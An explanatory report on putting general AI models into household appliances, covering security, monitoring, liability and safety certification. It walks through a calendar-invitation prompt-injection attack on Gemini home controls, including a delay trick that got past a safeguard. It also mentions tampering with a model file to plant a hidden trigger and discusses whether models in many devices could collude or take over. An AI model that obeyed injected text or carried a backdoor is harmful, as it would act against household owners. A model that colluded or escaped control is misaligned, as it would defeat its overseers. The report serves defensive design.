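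2. After that, every refrigerator sold has the new design, which adds another twelfth a year. It reaches 6/12, or half, after 11 years.

In general, if a product lasts L years and the new design takes R years to win the whole market, the time to reach half the stock is:

t = (L + R) / 2

The formula holds when R is no greater than L. With an immediate switch, R is zero, and a new design reaches half of homes in six years for refrigerators and two years for a device that people replace every four years. A design can't reach half of homes unless it wins at least half of sales, and the ten-year rise is optimistic for a product that starts at $3,100.

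If refrigerators with a built-in general model went on sale in 2030, when South Korea's programme is due to finish its chips, they would be in half of homes by about 2041. Cloud features can spread much faster, but only among appliances that already have the right hardware. A refrigerator bought in 2026 without a camera or a network connection will get neither Gemini nor the new Bixby, and it may well still be running in 2038.

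## How a general model changes a device's attack surface

A device's attack surface is every point where an outsider can send it input, extract data or change what it does. A water heater with a dial and no network connection has a very small attack surface, because an attacker has to stand next to it. Adding Wi-Fi makes the attack surface larger, and adding a general model enlarges it further, mostly in the supervisory layer. The exposure lasts as long as the device is in use, so a refrigerator that stays in a kitchen until 2038 is exposed to attackers until then.

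### Cameras and routers in botnets

Attackers were taking over household devices in large numbers long before anyone put general models in them. In late 2016, malware called Mirai infected cameras, video recorders and routers and joined them into a botnet, a group of hijacked machines that an operator commands from a distance. The operators used it for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website or network with so much traffic that real users cannot get through. Antonakakis, April and colleagues, in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, reconstructed how it spread:

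1. An infected device contacted random internet addresses to find others that accepted remote logins.
2. It tried ten usernames and passwords from a list of 62, which included factory settings for common devices.
3. When one worked, a separate program logged in, identified the type of processor and installed a matching version of the malware.
4. The newly infected device began its own search and waited for orders to attack.

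Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and about 600,000 at its peak. Its attack on security journalist Brian Krebs's website exceeded 600 gigabits per second.

The attacks were possible because the devices had general processors, even though their programs were narrow. A security camera only has to record and send pictures, but these cameras contained small Linux computers that could run almost any program. Flooding a website takes very little computing power, so they were capable of it. The 1970s garage door opener was safe from this kind of takeover because its only program was part of the chip. Many of today's microcontrollers fall in between, because attackers may be able to replace the firmware but have no operating system that would let them start another program.

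Botnets have since grown larger. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) describes four that had infected more than three million devices by March 2026, again mostly video recorders, cameras and routers. Some of their attacks reached about 30 terabits per second, 50 times the volume of the Krebs attack. The operators also sold other criminals access to the botnets. Two of the botnets allegedly infected devices behind firewalls, so a home network's firewall may not be enough to protect its devices.

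American, Canadian and German authorities moved against the four botnets that month and seized domain names and servers. The effect on attacks is hard to judge. Cloudflare (2026), which shields websites from such floods, blocked 805 attacks of more than 1 terabit per second in the second quarter, over six times as many as in the first. The number fell to 251 in the third quarter. Cloudflare links the drop to the police action, but new botnets were already appearing. Routers and cameras are still the main targets, accounting for more than 93% of targeted attacks on connected devices in data from the security company Zscaler (Pogorelec, 2026).

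### The same water heater in three versions

Much of this exposure comes from the network connection. To isolate the effect of the model, suppose that a manufacturer sells three versions of a water heater, all with Wi-Fi and a phone app:

| | Narrow firmware only | Narrow firmware and a cloud model | General model inside the heater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs accepted | Buttons and a few fixed app commands | Any sentence, plus emails or calendar entries that the assistant looks up | Any sentence, plus anything the model looks up |
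| Actions available | Change the target or schedule | The same, plus whatever else the assistant controls | The same, plus anything an intruder can run on the larger computer |
| Network access | The manufacturer's server | The manufacturer's server and the model provider | Possibly none for requests, but a connection for updates |
| Updates | Small firmware files | Firmware, plus changes to the model on the provider's servers | Firmware, an operating system and a model file of hundreds of megabytes |
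| Supply of the model | None | Another company's live service | A file, often adapted from another company's model |

A general model changes a device's inputs more than any other part of its attack surface. Narrow firmware can check that a new target is a number between 40 and 60 and reject everything else. No such simple test exists for the sentences a general model accepts, because a legitimate request can take almost any form.

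To get enough memory to run the model inside the heater, the manufacturer would probably also have to replace the microcontroller with a small Linux computer. The heater would then be the kind of machine that Mirai infected, even if nobody ever fooled the model.

An attacker could also tamper with the model file before the manufacturer downloads it, planting a harmful response to one particular phrase. Ordinary product tests would probably miss the change, and engineers cannot read a billion parameters as they would read a few pages of firmware.

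### Hidden instructions in a calendar invitation

Prompt injection is text or other input that makes a model follow an outsider's instructions. It works because a language model receives the manufacturer's instructions, the owner's request and any material it looks up as one sequence of tokens. Developers can mark which parts are only information, but the model may still follow instructions in them.

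Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, used this weakness to attack Google's Gemini assistants. The attacker needed the victim's email address but no access to the victim's account or devices. In the home-control attacks, the sequence was roughly this:

1. The attacker sends a calendar invitation whose title contains instructions for the assistant.
2. The owner asks the assistant about upcoming events, and it retrieves the title along with the others.
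3. The instructions tell the assistant to wait for the owner's next ordinary remark and then operate something in the home.
4. The owner makes such a remark, and the assistant carries out the order.

The delay got around one of Google's safeguards. Google had divided the assistant into parts for the calendar, the home and other services, and only a central model could start any of them, so the calendar part could not operate the home directly. But it passed the event titles to the central model, which then followed the attacker's instructions on the owner's next turn.

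Nassi and colleagues demonstrated 14 attack scenarios, using only their own accounts. These included turning on lights, opening a window, switching on a boiler, deleting calendar events, stealing information from emails and streaming video of the user. The boiler was vulnerable without a model of its own because it was connected to an assistant that had one. A manufacturer that makes a water heater with a narrow controller work with such an assistant takes on part of the assistant's attack surface.

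The team rated 73% of the threats as high to critical risk, using a method adapted from car security. Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3. Nearly all the attacks scored 3 for needing only ordinary equipment, 2 for expertise, 3 for opportunity, 2 for knowledge of the victim, 3 for preparation time and 2 for what the user had to do:

(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

Any score of 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely", which refers to how easy an attack is, not how often criminals attempt it. The boiler's rating also looks severe. Turning the boiler on counts as a moderate effect on safety, which makes the overall risk high, although a boiler with working safety functions would mostly waste electricity. The window's critical rating is easier to accept because an open window could let in a burglar.

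Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google in February 2025, and Google added several defences before the paper came out. The assistant now asks for confirmation before more of its sensitive actions, handles links more strictly, and uses classifiers to detect injected instructions. The researchers estimate that such measures reduce the risks to between very low and medium.

Asking the owner to confirm changes is probably the most useful defence for appliances because it does not depend on recognizing hostile text, which an attacker can reword endlessly. But owners asked to approve every change of temperature would soon do so without reading the requests. A manufacturer could require approval only for unusual changes, such as heating an empty house.

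*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) argues that prompt injection has become a form of multi-stage malware. It analyzes an attack that streams video, in which a calendar invitation gives the attacker access and a false role gets the model to exceed its task. The attacker's control is unreliable because the instructions take effect only when the assistant retrieves that event. Instructions that reached the assistant's saved preferences could last much longer.

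Devices with cameras and microphones can also receive injected instructions through pictures and sound. A smart speaker might pick up a voice from a television, and a household robot might read a printed sign. If an attacker hijacked the general model in a robot like Figure's, the faster networks below it would carry out harmful commands as smoothly as any others.

### What an intruder could do with surplus capability

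Mirai's operators mainly used infected cameras to send traffic, but newer botnets have more uses. Security Affairs' *Global law enforcement operation targets AISURU, Kimwolf, JackSkid botnet operators* lists spam, phishing, trying out stolen passwords and collecting web data with AI among the uses of Aisuru, one of the four botnets in the March operation. Poireault (2026) reports in *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies* that a newer botnet turns devices into lasting relays for other people's traffic. All of these uses exploit the device's processor and internet connection. If the device ran a general model, the intruder could use the model's language abilities as well.

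A hijacked device's computing power is worth little. A small computer that runs a 3-billion-parameter model at nine tokens a second could generate about 780,000 tokens a day, worth about 6 cents at the 2024 price of 8 cents per million tokens for a model of that size. Three million such devices would produce about $190,000 worth of text a day. That is a useful sum for a criminal, but anyone can already run an open model without hijacking appliances.

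The model's location is more valuable to an intruder. Spying on a household through an ordinary microphone would require sending out hours of sound and processing it elsewhere. A model inside a speaker or refrigerator could pick out the few sentences about passwords or holiday dates and send only those, which the owner would be less likely to notice. A capable model might also choose the next step of an attack without orders from a server, so seizing the server would do less to stop the attack. The small models that fit in household hardware are probably not reliable enough for that yet.

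If the model runs in the cloud, an intruder could copy the device's login details and use a much stronger model at the manufacturer's expense. This is easier to prevent. For a heater that handles ten requests a day, the manufacturer can set a low daily limit and restrict the model's output to short commands.

### One flaw in many products

Shared flaws helped the Mirai botnet spread. Antonakakis and colleagues found that the market shares and design decisions of a handful of manufacturers strongly influenced which devices it infected. A general model could spread a flaw more widely, because companies that make entirely different products may all build on the same model.

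Suppose 100 products each sell 100,000 units, and each product has a 1% chance per year of developing a serious flaw. On average, that makes 100,000 devices vulnerable each year, whether or not the products share a model. The difference is in how the flaws are distributed:

- If the flaws are independent, the chance that ten or more products develop one in the same year is less than one in ten million.
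- If all the products share a model and the flaw is in the model, there is a 1% chance each year that all ten million devices become vulnerable at once.

The second pattern is worse for everyone else on the internet, because a DDoS attack gets stronger as more devices take part. It could also affect the electricity supply. A 3-kilowatt element takes about seven minutes to heat a 30-litre tank from 50°C to 60°C. If an attacker raised the target temperature on 100,000 such heaters at once, the heaters would draw an extra 300 megawatts, roughly the output of a medium-sized power station, even though each was working within its normal limits.

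Sharing a model also has advantages. More people examine a widely used model, and a cloud provider can fix it for every customer at once, as Google did with its new defences. Products that share a model may not share every weakness, because each gives the model different instructions and permissions. For example, a command to open the windows has no effect on a coffee machine. The danger is greatest when products also share the surrounding software.

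General models can spread flaws to devices they never run on. If many manufacturers use the same coding agent, it may write the same mistake into all their firmware. But engineers can inspect and test that firmware before they ship it.

### Removing hacking from a model's training

An obvious remedy is to remove the abilities that a device does not need. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this on a very large scale with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. It removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training because anyone can download the model and Moonshot cannot recall it. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

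The cuts doubled the model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but it still solved 81% of the tasks, far more than the 33.3% solved by its predecessor, Kimi K3. Exploiting a flaw mostly requires understanding what a program does and working through a long series of steps. Moonshot kept the training that develops those skills because it wanted the model to be good at programming.

Kimi K3 itself may be evidence that missing data can make more of a difference. It was weak at hacking for a model with its general abilities. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot may have trained it largely on answers from Anthropic's Claude models, which block advanced requests about cyberattacks. If so, the missing data held back its hacking ability until further training made up most of the difference. This explanation depends on a disputed allegation about the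 data's source, and NIST, the American standards agency, describes the government tests of Kimi K3 as preliminary.

Moonshot's result is weak evidence about models small enough for appliances. Kimi K3.1 Pro has nearly 3 trillion parameters, a thousand times as many as the largest model that runs at reading speed on a Raspberry Pi 5. A small model has much less general skill from which to reconstruct a missing ability, so removing data might work better. A small model would also be much worse at hacking to begin with. Developers could test the effect of removing the data by training the same small model with and without it, as Moonshot did with its large one.

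For appliances, the bigger difficulty is that the abilities most useful to an intruder may be the ones the product needs. A voice assistant that understands a request for hot water at seven can also understand a conversation about when the family will be away, and no choice of training data removes the second ability while keeping the first.

Restricting what a model can output is more dependable. slvDev's espresso model, with its short fixed vocabulary, could not write a working web address for a phishing message. A manufacturer could program the firmware to accept only a dozen commands from a general model. This would limit the damage from prompt injection, but an intruder who took over the computer could bypass the firmware's check and use the model directly. Only a model that lacks the abilities an attacker wants, such as a recognizer with six possible labels, protects against both attacks.

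### What limits the damage, and what AI can repair

A hijacked model can do only what the hardware around it allows. If the water heater keeps its control loop on a separate microcontroller that accepts targets between 40°C and 60°C, an attacker who controls the model cannot heat the water beyond 60°C. Water that hot can still cause serious burns within seconds, so the heater would also need a valve that mixes in cold water before the tap, or a lower maximum for targets the model sets. A hardware cut-off would protect against overheating even if the microcontroller failed. To protect the electricity supply, the firmware could delay each remote change by a random time of up to an hour. For 100,000 heaters, this would reduce the extra load from 300 megawatts to about 35.

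Limited memory also helps protect a device. An intruder cannot load a general model onto a microcontroller with a few hundred kilobytes of memory, and a small model that handles only a short request has little room for hidden instructions. A manufacturer can also deny the model access to email, calendars and web pages, which removes the route that Nassi and colleagues used. This would make the model less useful, because the heater could no longer warm the water for guests listed in the owner's calendar.

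AI can also make existing firmware safer. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that a Microsoft model for finding software flaws scored 96% on CyberGym, a standard test. Microsoft's system halves the cost by giving 90% of routine scanning work to this cheaper model and only the hardest cases to a more expensive one. CyberGym covers software in general, and firmware is harder to check because its behaviour depends on sensors and other parts. The simulators that Zhao and colleagues used to test firmware should help.

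Attackers have similar tools, including Kimi K3.1 Pro. A manufacturer has an advantage before the product goes on sale because it can search its own code for flaws first. After that, the advantage shifts to attackers, because a patch protects only the devices that receive it, whatever the law requires manufacturers to fix. Pogorelec reports that attackers are still trying to exploit a 13-year-old flaw in Linksys routers.

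Narrow firmware benefits most from AI tools that examine code. An 8-kilobyte program is short enough for an AI system to examine line by line, and engineers can test the program's responses across the whole range of temperatures and targets. Engineers can check the software around a general model in the same way, but they cannot test every sentence that someone might say to the model.

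## Who can monitor, update and answer for models in devices

Some of a general model's faults will therefore appear only after customers buy the product. Somebody then has to notice the fault, correct it and pay for any harm. Who can do this depends mostly on where the model runs. Nearly all the evidence below concerns the supervisory layer, where a model would interpret requests and choose targets for the control loop.

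### A cloud model and two kinds of local model

A manufacturer that wants its water heater to understand spoken requests has three main options:

| | Cloud model | Model in the heater, with updates | Model in the heater, no updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the logs | The model provider and usually the manufacturer | The heater, plus whatever it sends to the manufacturer | The heater, if it keeps any |
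| Who can withdraw the model | The provider, for every heater at once | The manufacturer, for heaters that are online | Nobody, without reaching each heater |
| When support ends | Spoken requests stop working | The model keeps working but gets no more fixes | Nothing changes |

If a cloud model starts misreading requests, the provider can restore the previous version within minutes. But the provider can also change the model before the manufacturer's engineers have tested the new version. The manufacturer can ask for a fixed version, which stays available only until the provider retires it. When either company ends the service, a heater that relied on the model is still useful only if its buttons and schedule work without the cloud.

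Updating a model inside the heater is slower. A billion-parameter model takes up about 0.6 gigabytes, so replacing it in ten million heaters means sending about 6 million gigabytes. If 95% of the heaters install the new version, half a million still have the faulty one.

Without updates, the manufacturer can only warn owners or send technicians, and ten million visits at $100 each would cost $1 billion. If the designers included a switch that turns off the model and leaves the narrow firmware running, using it would be far cheaper. One advantage of having no updates is that the model in the device stays the same as the one that passed the factory tests.

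### Reading the logs of ten million heaters

If ten million heaters each handle ten requests a day, they produce 100 million log entries a day. A person who spends 30 seconds on each entry can review 960 in an eight-hour day. A team of 100 could review 96,000 entries, or about 0.1%, and reviewing them all would take about 104,000 people.

A random sample of 0.1% of requests is enough to find common faults, but rare ones take longer to find. At 100 million requests a day, a model that misreads one request in 10,000 makes 10,000 errors a day, and the team sees about ten of them. If it misreads one in a million, it makes 100 errors a day, and the team sees roughly one for every ten days and 1,000 errors.

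The manufacturer could use a second model as a filter that checks every entry and sends the most suspicious 0.1% to the reviewers. If the filter caught 90% of the rare errors, the reviewers would receive 90 errors a day among tens of thousands of false alarms. A filter built on the same model as the heater might miss the errors because it would misinterpret the same requests.

Some problems show up only across many log entries. A command to raise a heater's target from 50°C to 60°C is ordinary, but alarming if 100,000 heaters receive it in the same minute. The manufacturer can detect this by counting commands, without anyone reading what owners said.

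### Privacy and monitoring

A local model can keep a family's conversations inside the home, but then the manufacturer cannot see when the model misunderstands someone or when someone misuses it.

One compromise is to log the model's commands instead of the owner's words. For each command, the narrow firmware could store the time, the old target and the new one. At 200 bytes per entry and ten entries a day, a year's log would take up 730 kilobytes and fit in the flash of many cheap boards. The owner could hand over the log after an accident. If the firmware runs on a separate microcontroller, an intruder who takes over the model's computer would also have a harder time altering the log.

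Under this compromise, the record shows that the model chose 60°C but not whether the owner asked for it. The commands alone can still reveal private facts, since a heater that nobody uses for two weeks suggests an empty house. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) leaves manufacturers to balance accountability and privacy. From December 2027, their connected products must record security-relevant activity and let users opt out of the recording, but may process only the data they need for their purpose.

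### Why nobody can recall released weights

Many local models will probably start from released weights, parameters that anyone can download. If the developer later finds a serious fault, it can remove the weights from its website, but existing copies will still work without an internet connection. Other people may also have published quantized or fine-tuned versions under new names. The developer usually doesn't know which manufacturers use the model, so it can't warn them directly.

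A manufacturer can still replace the model in its own products if those products accept updates and it knows which ones contain the model. The Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to keep a list of each product's main software components, which would help if the list includes the model file as well as the code.

Released weights cannot be recalled, which also protects manufacturers and owners. If the developer closes or changes its terms, the manufacturer can keep using and repairing the model, whereas a cloud provider can withdraw a model that its customers still want.

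### Could models in many devices act together?

The faults described so far are misunderstandings, but some people expect a more serious problem, in which capable models pursue their own aims and help each other. Liron, whose post *Goal-Completeness is like Turing-Completeness for AGI* compared general AI to general-purpose chips, predicts that an AI able to pursue any goal will eventually run on a laptop. Liron thinks people would choose such systems over narrow ones because they would perform better. In most of the futures Liron imagines, people then lose control, either to one system that rapidly improves itself or to a few that make a deal with each other.

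The computer engineer who replied to the post argued that designers can plan for a machine that is trying to betray people, provided it cannot recruit other machines. To plan a betrayal, a model needs far more computing power than its task requires and a way to carry its thoughts from one moment to the next, and designers can deny it both. The engineer explained that many self-driving systems assess the road frame by frame and pass on only specific facts, such as the speed of nearby cars, so they have nowhere to store a plan.

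Designers can also limit what a machine can reach, for example by putting a robot arm on a fixed mount. The engineer had worked on a self-driving product in which a separate microcontroller took control from the model under certain conditions. The engineer had also seen a water heater whose designer added a thermal fuse because they did not trust the microcontroller.

Liron answered that the engineer was assuming too much about how general AI would work, and that the ways in which systems might team up are hard to predict. Much depends on whether manufacturers will accept these limits when a competitor sells a less restricted product. The pressure to drop them is strong for a household robot, which is more useful if it remembers yesterday and can look things up. It is weak for a water heater, whose designer could apply the engineer's limits without losing much:

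- **Memory:** The firmware erases the model's working memory after each request and stores the family's habits as an ordinary schedule.
- **Spare computing power:** The firmware switches off the model's processor between requests, which is nearly all the time.
- **Reach:** The model has no network connection, and the firmware accepts only a dozen commands from it.

These limits make it hard for models to collude, but identical models can still make the same mistake at the same time. If ten million heaters received the same storm warning through their firmware, their models might all turn on the heat at the same moment. Random delays would reduce this risk, as they would in an attack.

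A cloud model is harder to restrict. The manufacturer controls which commands its heaters accept, but the provider decides how much memory and computing power the model has, and the same model may serve many brands.

The models that fit in an appliance today are probably too weak for the kind of planning Liron fears. That could change during a heater's lifetime. If the model size needed for the same abilities shrank threefold a year, an optimistic rate, what now takes a trillion parameters would take a billion in a little over six years. A heater with enough memory could then receive such a model as a routine update. It is therefore safer to build the limits on reach into the hardware from the start.

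### Drexler's case for bounded services

The AI researcher Eric Drexler has argued since 2019 for a more general version of the engineer's approach. He thinks people can get the benefits of very capable AI from a collection of services that each have a limited task. When people need a new service, existing ones can help develop it. Drexler considers a single powerful agent with open-ended goals both riskier and harder to build than an equally capable set of services.

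Drexler argues, in part, that limited goals discourage side effects, because a service that has to finish one job with few resources gains nothing by gathering more for later. To prevent collusion, he would use models with different knowledge and roles. Some would propose solutions and others would look for flaws in them, with no memory of earlier rounds.

General models can fit into this scheme because developers routinely use fine-tuning and instructions to give one language model many limited roles. But Drexler acknowledged in 2023 that language models had made general agents easier to build than he had expected, and he warned that a model without goals can readily act like one that has them.

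Critics reply that people will build general agents anyway because they are useful. Someone who wants an AI to earn money by any means, with little supervision, will not settle for a set of limited services. In a conflict, a single system that sees the whole situation might also decide faster than several that check each other. A defender of Drexler's approach answered that a system that keeps modifying itself would fail normal acceptance testing, since the buyer would not receive the system the engineers had tested. Another critic pointed out that a collection of services might still behave like one agent with a single goal, and that Drexler had not ruled this out.

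Drexler's case is convincing for a water heater. The owner wants one limited service, and an agent with open-ended goals would be neither more profitable nor usefully faster. The objections are stronger for a home hub, because one assistant that manages meals, heating and the front door is more convenient than several separate ones.

### The EU's AI Act

Under the AI Act, most duties for general-purpose models fall on the model's provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that providers must tell companies building on a model what the model can and cannot do. Providers must also keep technical documentation for the authorities, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

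The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10²³ calculations to train. A common estimate is:

training calculations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

By this estimate, a 3-billion-parameter model crosses the threshold when trained on 5.6 trillion tokens, and a billion-parameter model at 17 trillion, both realistic amounts. A model with 135 million parameters would need 123 trillion, so the smallest language models will usually fall below the threshold. The Commission can still count one as general-purpose if it does a wide range of tasks well.

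An appliance maker that fine-tunes a model becomes a provider itself only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. If the original training used 5.6 trillion tokens, fine-tuning on 100 million tokens of household requests would use about 1/56,000 of that computing power. Hardly any appliance maker will exceed the threshold, and one that did would only have to document its own changes.

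Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties, so a manufacturer that downloads such a model may have to rely on whatever the developer chooses to publish. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk," a category that normally begins at 10²⁵ calculations. Only providers of models in that category have to track and report serious incidents under the rules for general-purpose models, and a model that fits in an appliance is unlikely to be in it.

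From 2 August 2028, stricter rules will apply to high-risk AI built into products, according to Leaseurope's *new application dates high risk ai system rules*. These rules can cover AI that serves as a safety component. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, excludes AI used only for convenience or user assistance, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

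### Security and support duties

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026 (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*), and they also cover products sold before that date. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it must send a warning within 24 hours, more detail within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The timetable for severe security incidents is similar. If a model misunderstood its owner and no attacker was involved, the manufacturer would probably not have to report it, unless the error exposed private data or disabled an important function.

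Under the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers must fix security flaws for as long as people are likely to use the product, and for at least five years unless its expected life is shorter. They must state at the time of purchase when this support will end. Most of the Act's duties begin on 11 December 2027 and cover older products only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

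A heater that lasts 12 years should therefore get about 12 years of support. But a manufacturer may consider how long its suppliers support essential components, and a model developer might support a model for only a year or two. If manufacturers settled on five years of support and sales were steady, seven of every twelve heaters in use would no longer receive fixes. A company must warn its users before it closes, but nobody has to take over its updates.

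A cloud service counts as part of the product if the manufacturer designed it, or had it designed, and the product can't perform one of its functions without it. The manufacturer's software for connecting to another company's general cloud model meets this definition, but the model itself probably doesn't.

Britain's rules are narrower. The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022, whose requirements for connected consumer products took effect in April 2024, bans universal default passwords and requires manufacturers to give people a way to report flaws. Manufacturers must also state how long they will provide security updates, but the law sets no minimum period.

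### Who pays when a model causes an injury

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. It counts software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. According to Inside Privacy, a legal blog, the directive will probably lead to more claims.

Suppose a manufacturer puts a water heater on sale in January 2027. It has licensed a 3-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned it and let it choose targets up to 60°C. The heater normally keeps the water at 45°C and has no valve to mix in cold water. The owner asks for a nice warm bath for a visiting grandmother, the model chooses 60°C, and she suffers burns that cost €200,000 in treatment and other losses. Responsibility would probably divide like this:

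1. The heater's manufacturer is liable if the heater was less safe than people are entitled to expect. It answers for the model too, because it chose to build the model in.
2. The model provider is also liable if the model was defective and made the heater defective. It can defend itself by proving that the fault lay in the heater's design or in the manufacturer's instructions. That defence looks strong here, since the manufacturer let a language model choose scalding temperatures.
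3. If both are liable, the grandmother can claim the full €200,000 from either company. The one that pays can then seek a share from the other under national law. A court could reduce the sum if she was partly at fault.

The documentation that the AI Act requires could affect how the companies divide the cost. If the provider had warned in it that the model often misjudges temperatures, the manufacturer's position would be worse. The manufacturer would have a better claim against the provider if the provider had known about the problem and left it out of the documentation.

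If volunteers had developed the model outside any business and released it for free, the manufacturer would probably bear the whole cost, because the directive does not cover such software. If an attacker had caused the mistake with a malicious calendar invitation, the manufacturer would still owe full compensation for a defective heater and would have to report the exploited flaw within 24 hours.

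The manufacturer also remains responsible for missing safety updates for as long as it can supply them. This creates an incentive to sell devices that cannot be updated, though the Cyber Resilience Act will largely remove that option. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product goes on the market, but some heaters last longer.

The grandmother would normally have to prove that the heater was defective. But if the manufacturer has relevant records and fails to disclose them when the court requires it, the court presumes a defect. If a local model kept no records, the court can still presume a defect when one is likely and the technology makes proof excessively difficult. Without logs, the manufacturer may then be unable to show that the owner asked for 60°C.

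## Safety assurance when a general model is in the device

Before a heater goes on sale, its manufacturer has to show that it is unlikely to injure anyone. Engineers have established methods of showing this for narrow controllers, but several of these methods do not work for a general model. The problem is most serious in the control loop and the safety functions that guard it. If the control loop and safety functions limit what the supervisory layer can do, the manufacturer can often leave that layer out of the safety case.

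### How a water heater's firmware passes

The main standard for electronic controls in household appliances is IEC 60730, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. Its Annex H sorts control functions into three classes, as the testing company Intertek (2026) explains:

- **Class A:** Nobody relies on the function for safety.
- **Class B:** The function prevents fire, electric shock or injury, and must still do so after any single fault.
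- **Class C:** The function prevents special hazards such as explosions, and must withstand a second fault as well.

Microchip's *Software Classes*, a chip maker's guide, defines Class C a little differently, as code that prevents hazards without the help of other protective devices. By that definition, adding an independent cut-off may move a heater's firmware from Class C to Class B. Its examples include thermal cut-outs for Class B and automatic gas burner controls for Class C. Microchip also describes the standard as mandatory for home appliances sold in Europe.

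Suppose the firmware has to cut the power when the tank overheats, a Class B function. The assessment goes roughly like this:

1. Engineers list the hazards, such as scalding and fire. IEC 60730-1 does not explicitly require this step, but the standard for the finished product may, and many manufacturers do it anyway.
2. They specify the safety function exactly. For example, the element must be off within two seconds of the water reaching 85°C.
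3. They set bounds on the inputs. A reading below 0°C or above 100°C means a broken sensor, so the firmware switches the element off.
4. They predict what happens if each component fails. Testers then cause some of these faults on purpose, for example by short-circuiting the sensor.
5. Assessors review the firmware's specification, design, coding and test results, and the manufacturer's system for tracking versions.
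6. A laboratory exposes the heater to electrical interference and tests the safety function before and after.

The firmware also has to check its own chip. Microchip supplies ready-made tests for parts including the clock, memory and analog inputs. One microcontroller that tests itself periodically can be enough for Class B, according to Electronic Design's *Safety Matters In Home Appliance Design*, while Class C usually needs two channels. After approval, the manufacturer has to control which firmware version it ships and test the safety function on the production line.

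IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, sets numerical targets called safety integrity levels, or SILs. For a function that works continuously, SIL 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and each of the three higher levels is ten times stricter than the one below it. Robotics 24/7's *Sonair unveils world’s first safety-certified 3D ultrasonic sensor for human-robot collaboration* describes a SIL 2 sensor with fewer than 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or fewer than one in about 760 years of operation.

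ISO 26262 applies similar methods to electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could occur, and how easily the driver could avoid the harm. The ratings determine how strict the development process must be.

The numerical targets mainly cover random hardware failures. Both standards rely on careful specification, review and testing to control design mistakes. A general model's errors are closer to design mistakes, so engineers have no failure rates to look up for them.

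### What changes with a general model

Suppose the manufacturer replaces all the firmware with a general model that reads the temperature, responds to the owner's speech and sets the heater power. Engineers can still test the hardware by short-circuiting the sensor. The chip can still check that its copy of the model is intact, but that check doesn't detect mistakes the model learned in training.

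Specification is harder. In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues (2026) describe a paradox: machine learning is most useful where nobody can write an exact specification, such as a definition of what a human looks like, but engineers need one to test against. The training data have to serve as the specification instead. The team was building a detector to stop a robot arm when a person comes near. They could specify operating conditions, such as a walking speed of up to 1.6 metres a second, but found it impossible to derive definite requirements for the model's performance at the outset.

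A general model also has too many possible inputs to test. If the heater's sensor gives 1,024 possible readings and the owner can choose any of 21 targets from 40°C to 60°C, there are 21,504 combinations, and a test program can try them all. The sum of past errors adds more combinations, but engineers can cover those too because the firmware caps the sum. A spoken request of 20 tokens, from a vocabulary of 32,768, has 32,768²⁰ possible forms, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Nearly all are gibberish, but there are still far more sensible requests than any test could cover.

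Updating the model can change its behaviour on inputs the update was not meant to affect. When engineers correct one line of firmware, they can usually trace which functions use it, but fine-tuning a model to understand "lukewarm" may also change its response to "boiling". Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose limiting the damage with contracts, which state explicitly what each component assumes and guarantees. If the firmware accepts only targets from 40°C to 60°C, that guarantee holds after any update to the model, but evidence that the model chooses well within the range has to be gathered again.

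### Repeatable answers and predictable ones

A language model can give different answers to the same request. In the comments on *Goal-Completeness is like Turing-Completeness for AGI*, the computer engineer's complaint about models with lasting thoughts was partly that they would be non-deterministic, and so "forever" unreliable. But engineers can make a model repeatable, meaning that the same input always produces the same output:

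- They have the model always pick the most likely token, or fix the sequence of random numbers it uses.
- They keep the parameters, the software and the type of chip the same.
- They clear the model's memory between requests, or record its contents.
- They fix the order of the arithmetic. A computer that kept three significant digits would add 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right and get 1,000, but would get 1,010 if it added the two fours first. Differences this small can occasionally change which token comes out on top.

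A cloud server may group a request with other requests, which differ each time, and this makes the order of arithmetic operations harder to control. A model that serves one household does not have this problem.

With a repeatable model, engineers can reproduce a failure after an accident and check whether an update has changed any earlier answers. They still cannot predict what the model will do with a sentence nobody has tried. It might always choose 42°C for "a warm bath for Grandma" and 60°C for "a nice hot soak for Gran".

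### Three million clean trials

Where engineers cannot test every input, they can test a random sample and estimate the failure rate. Let p be the chance of a dangerous mistake per request. The chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

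p ≈ 3/n

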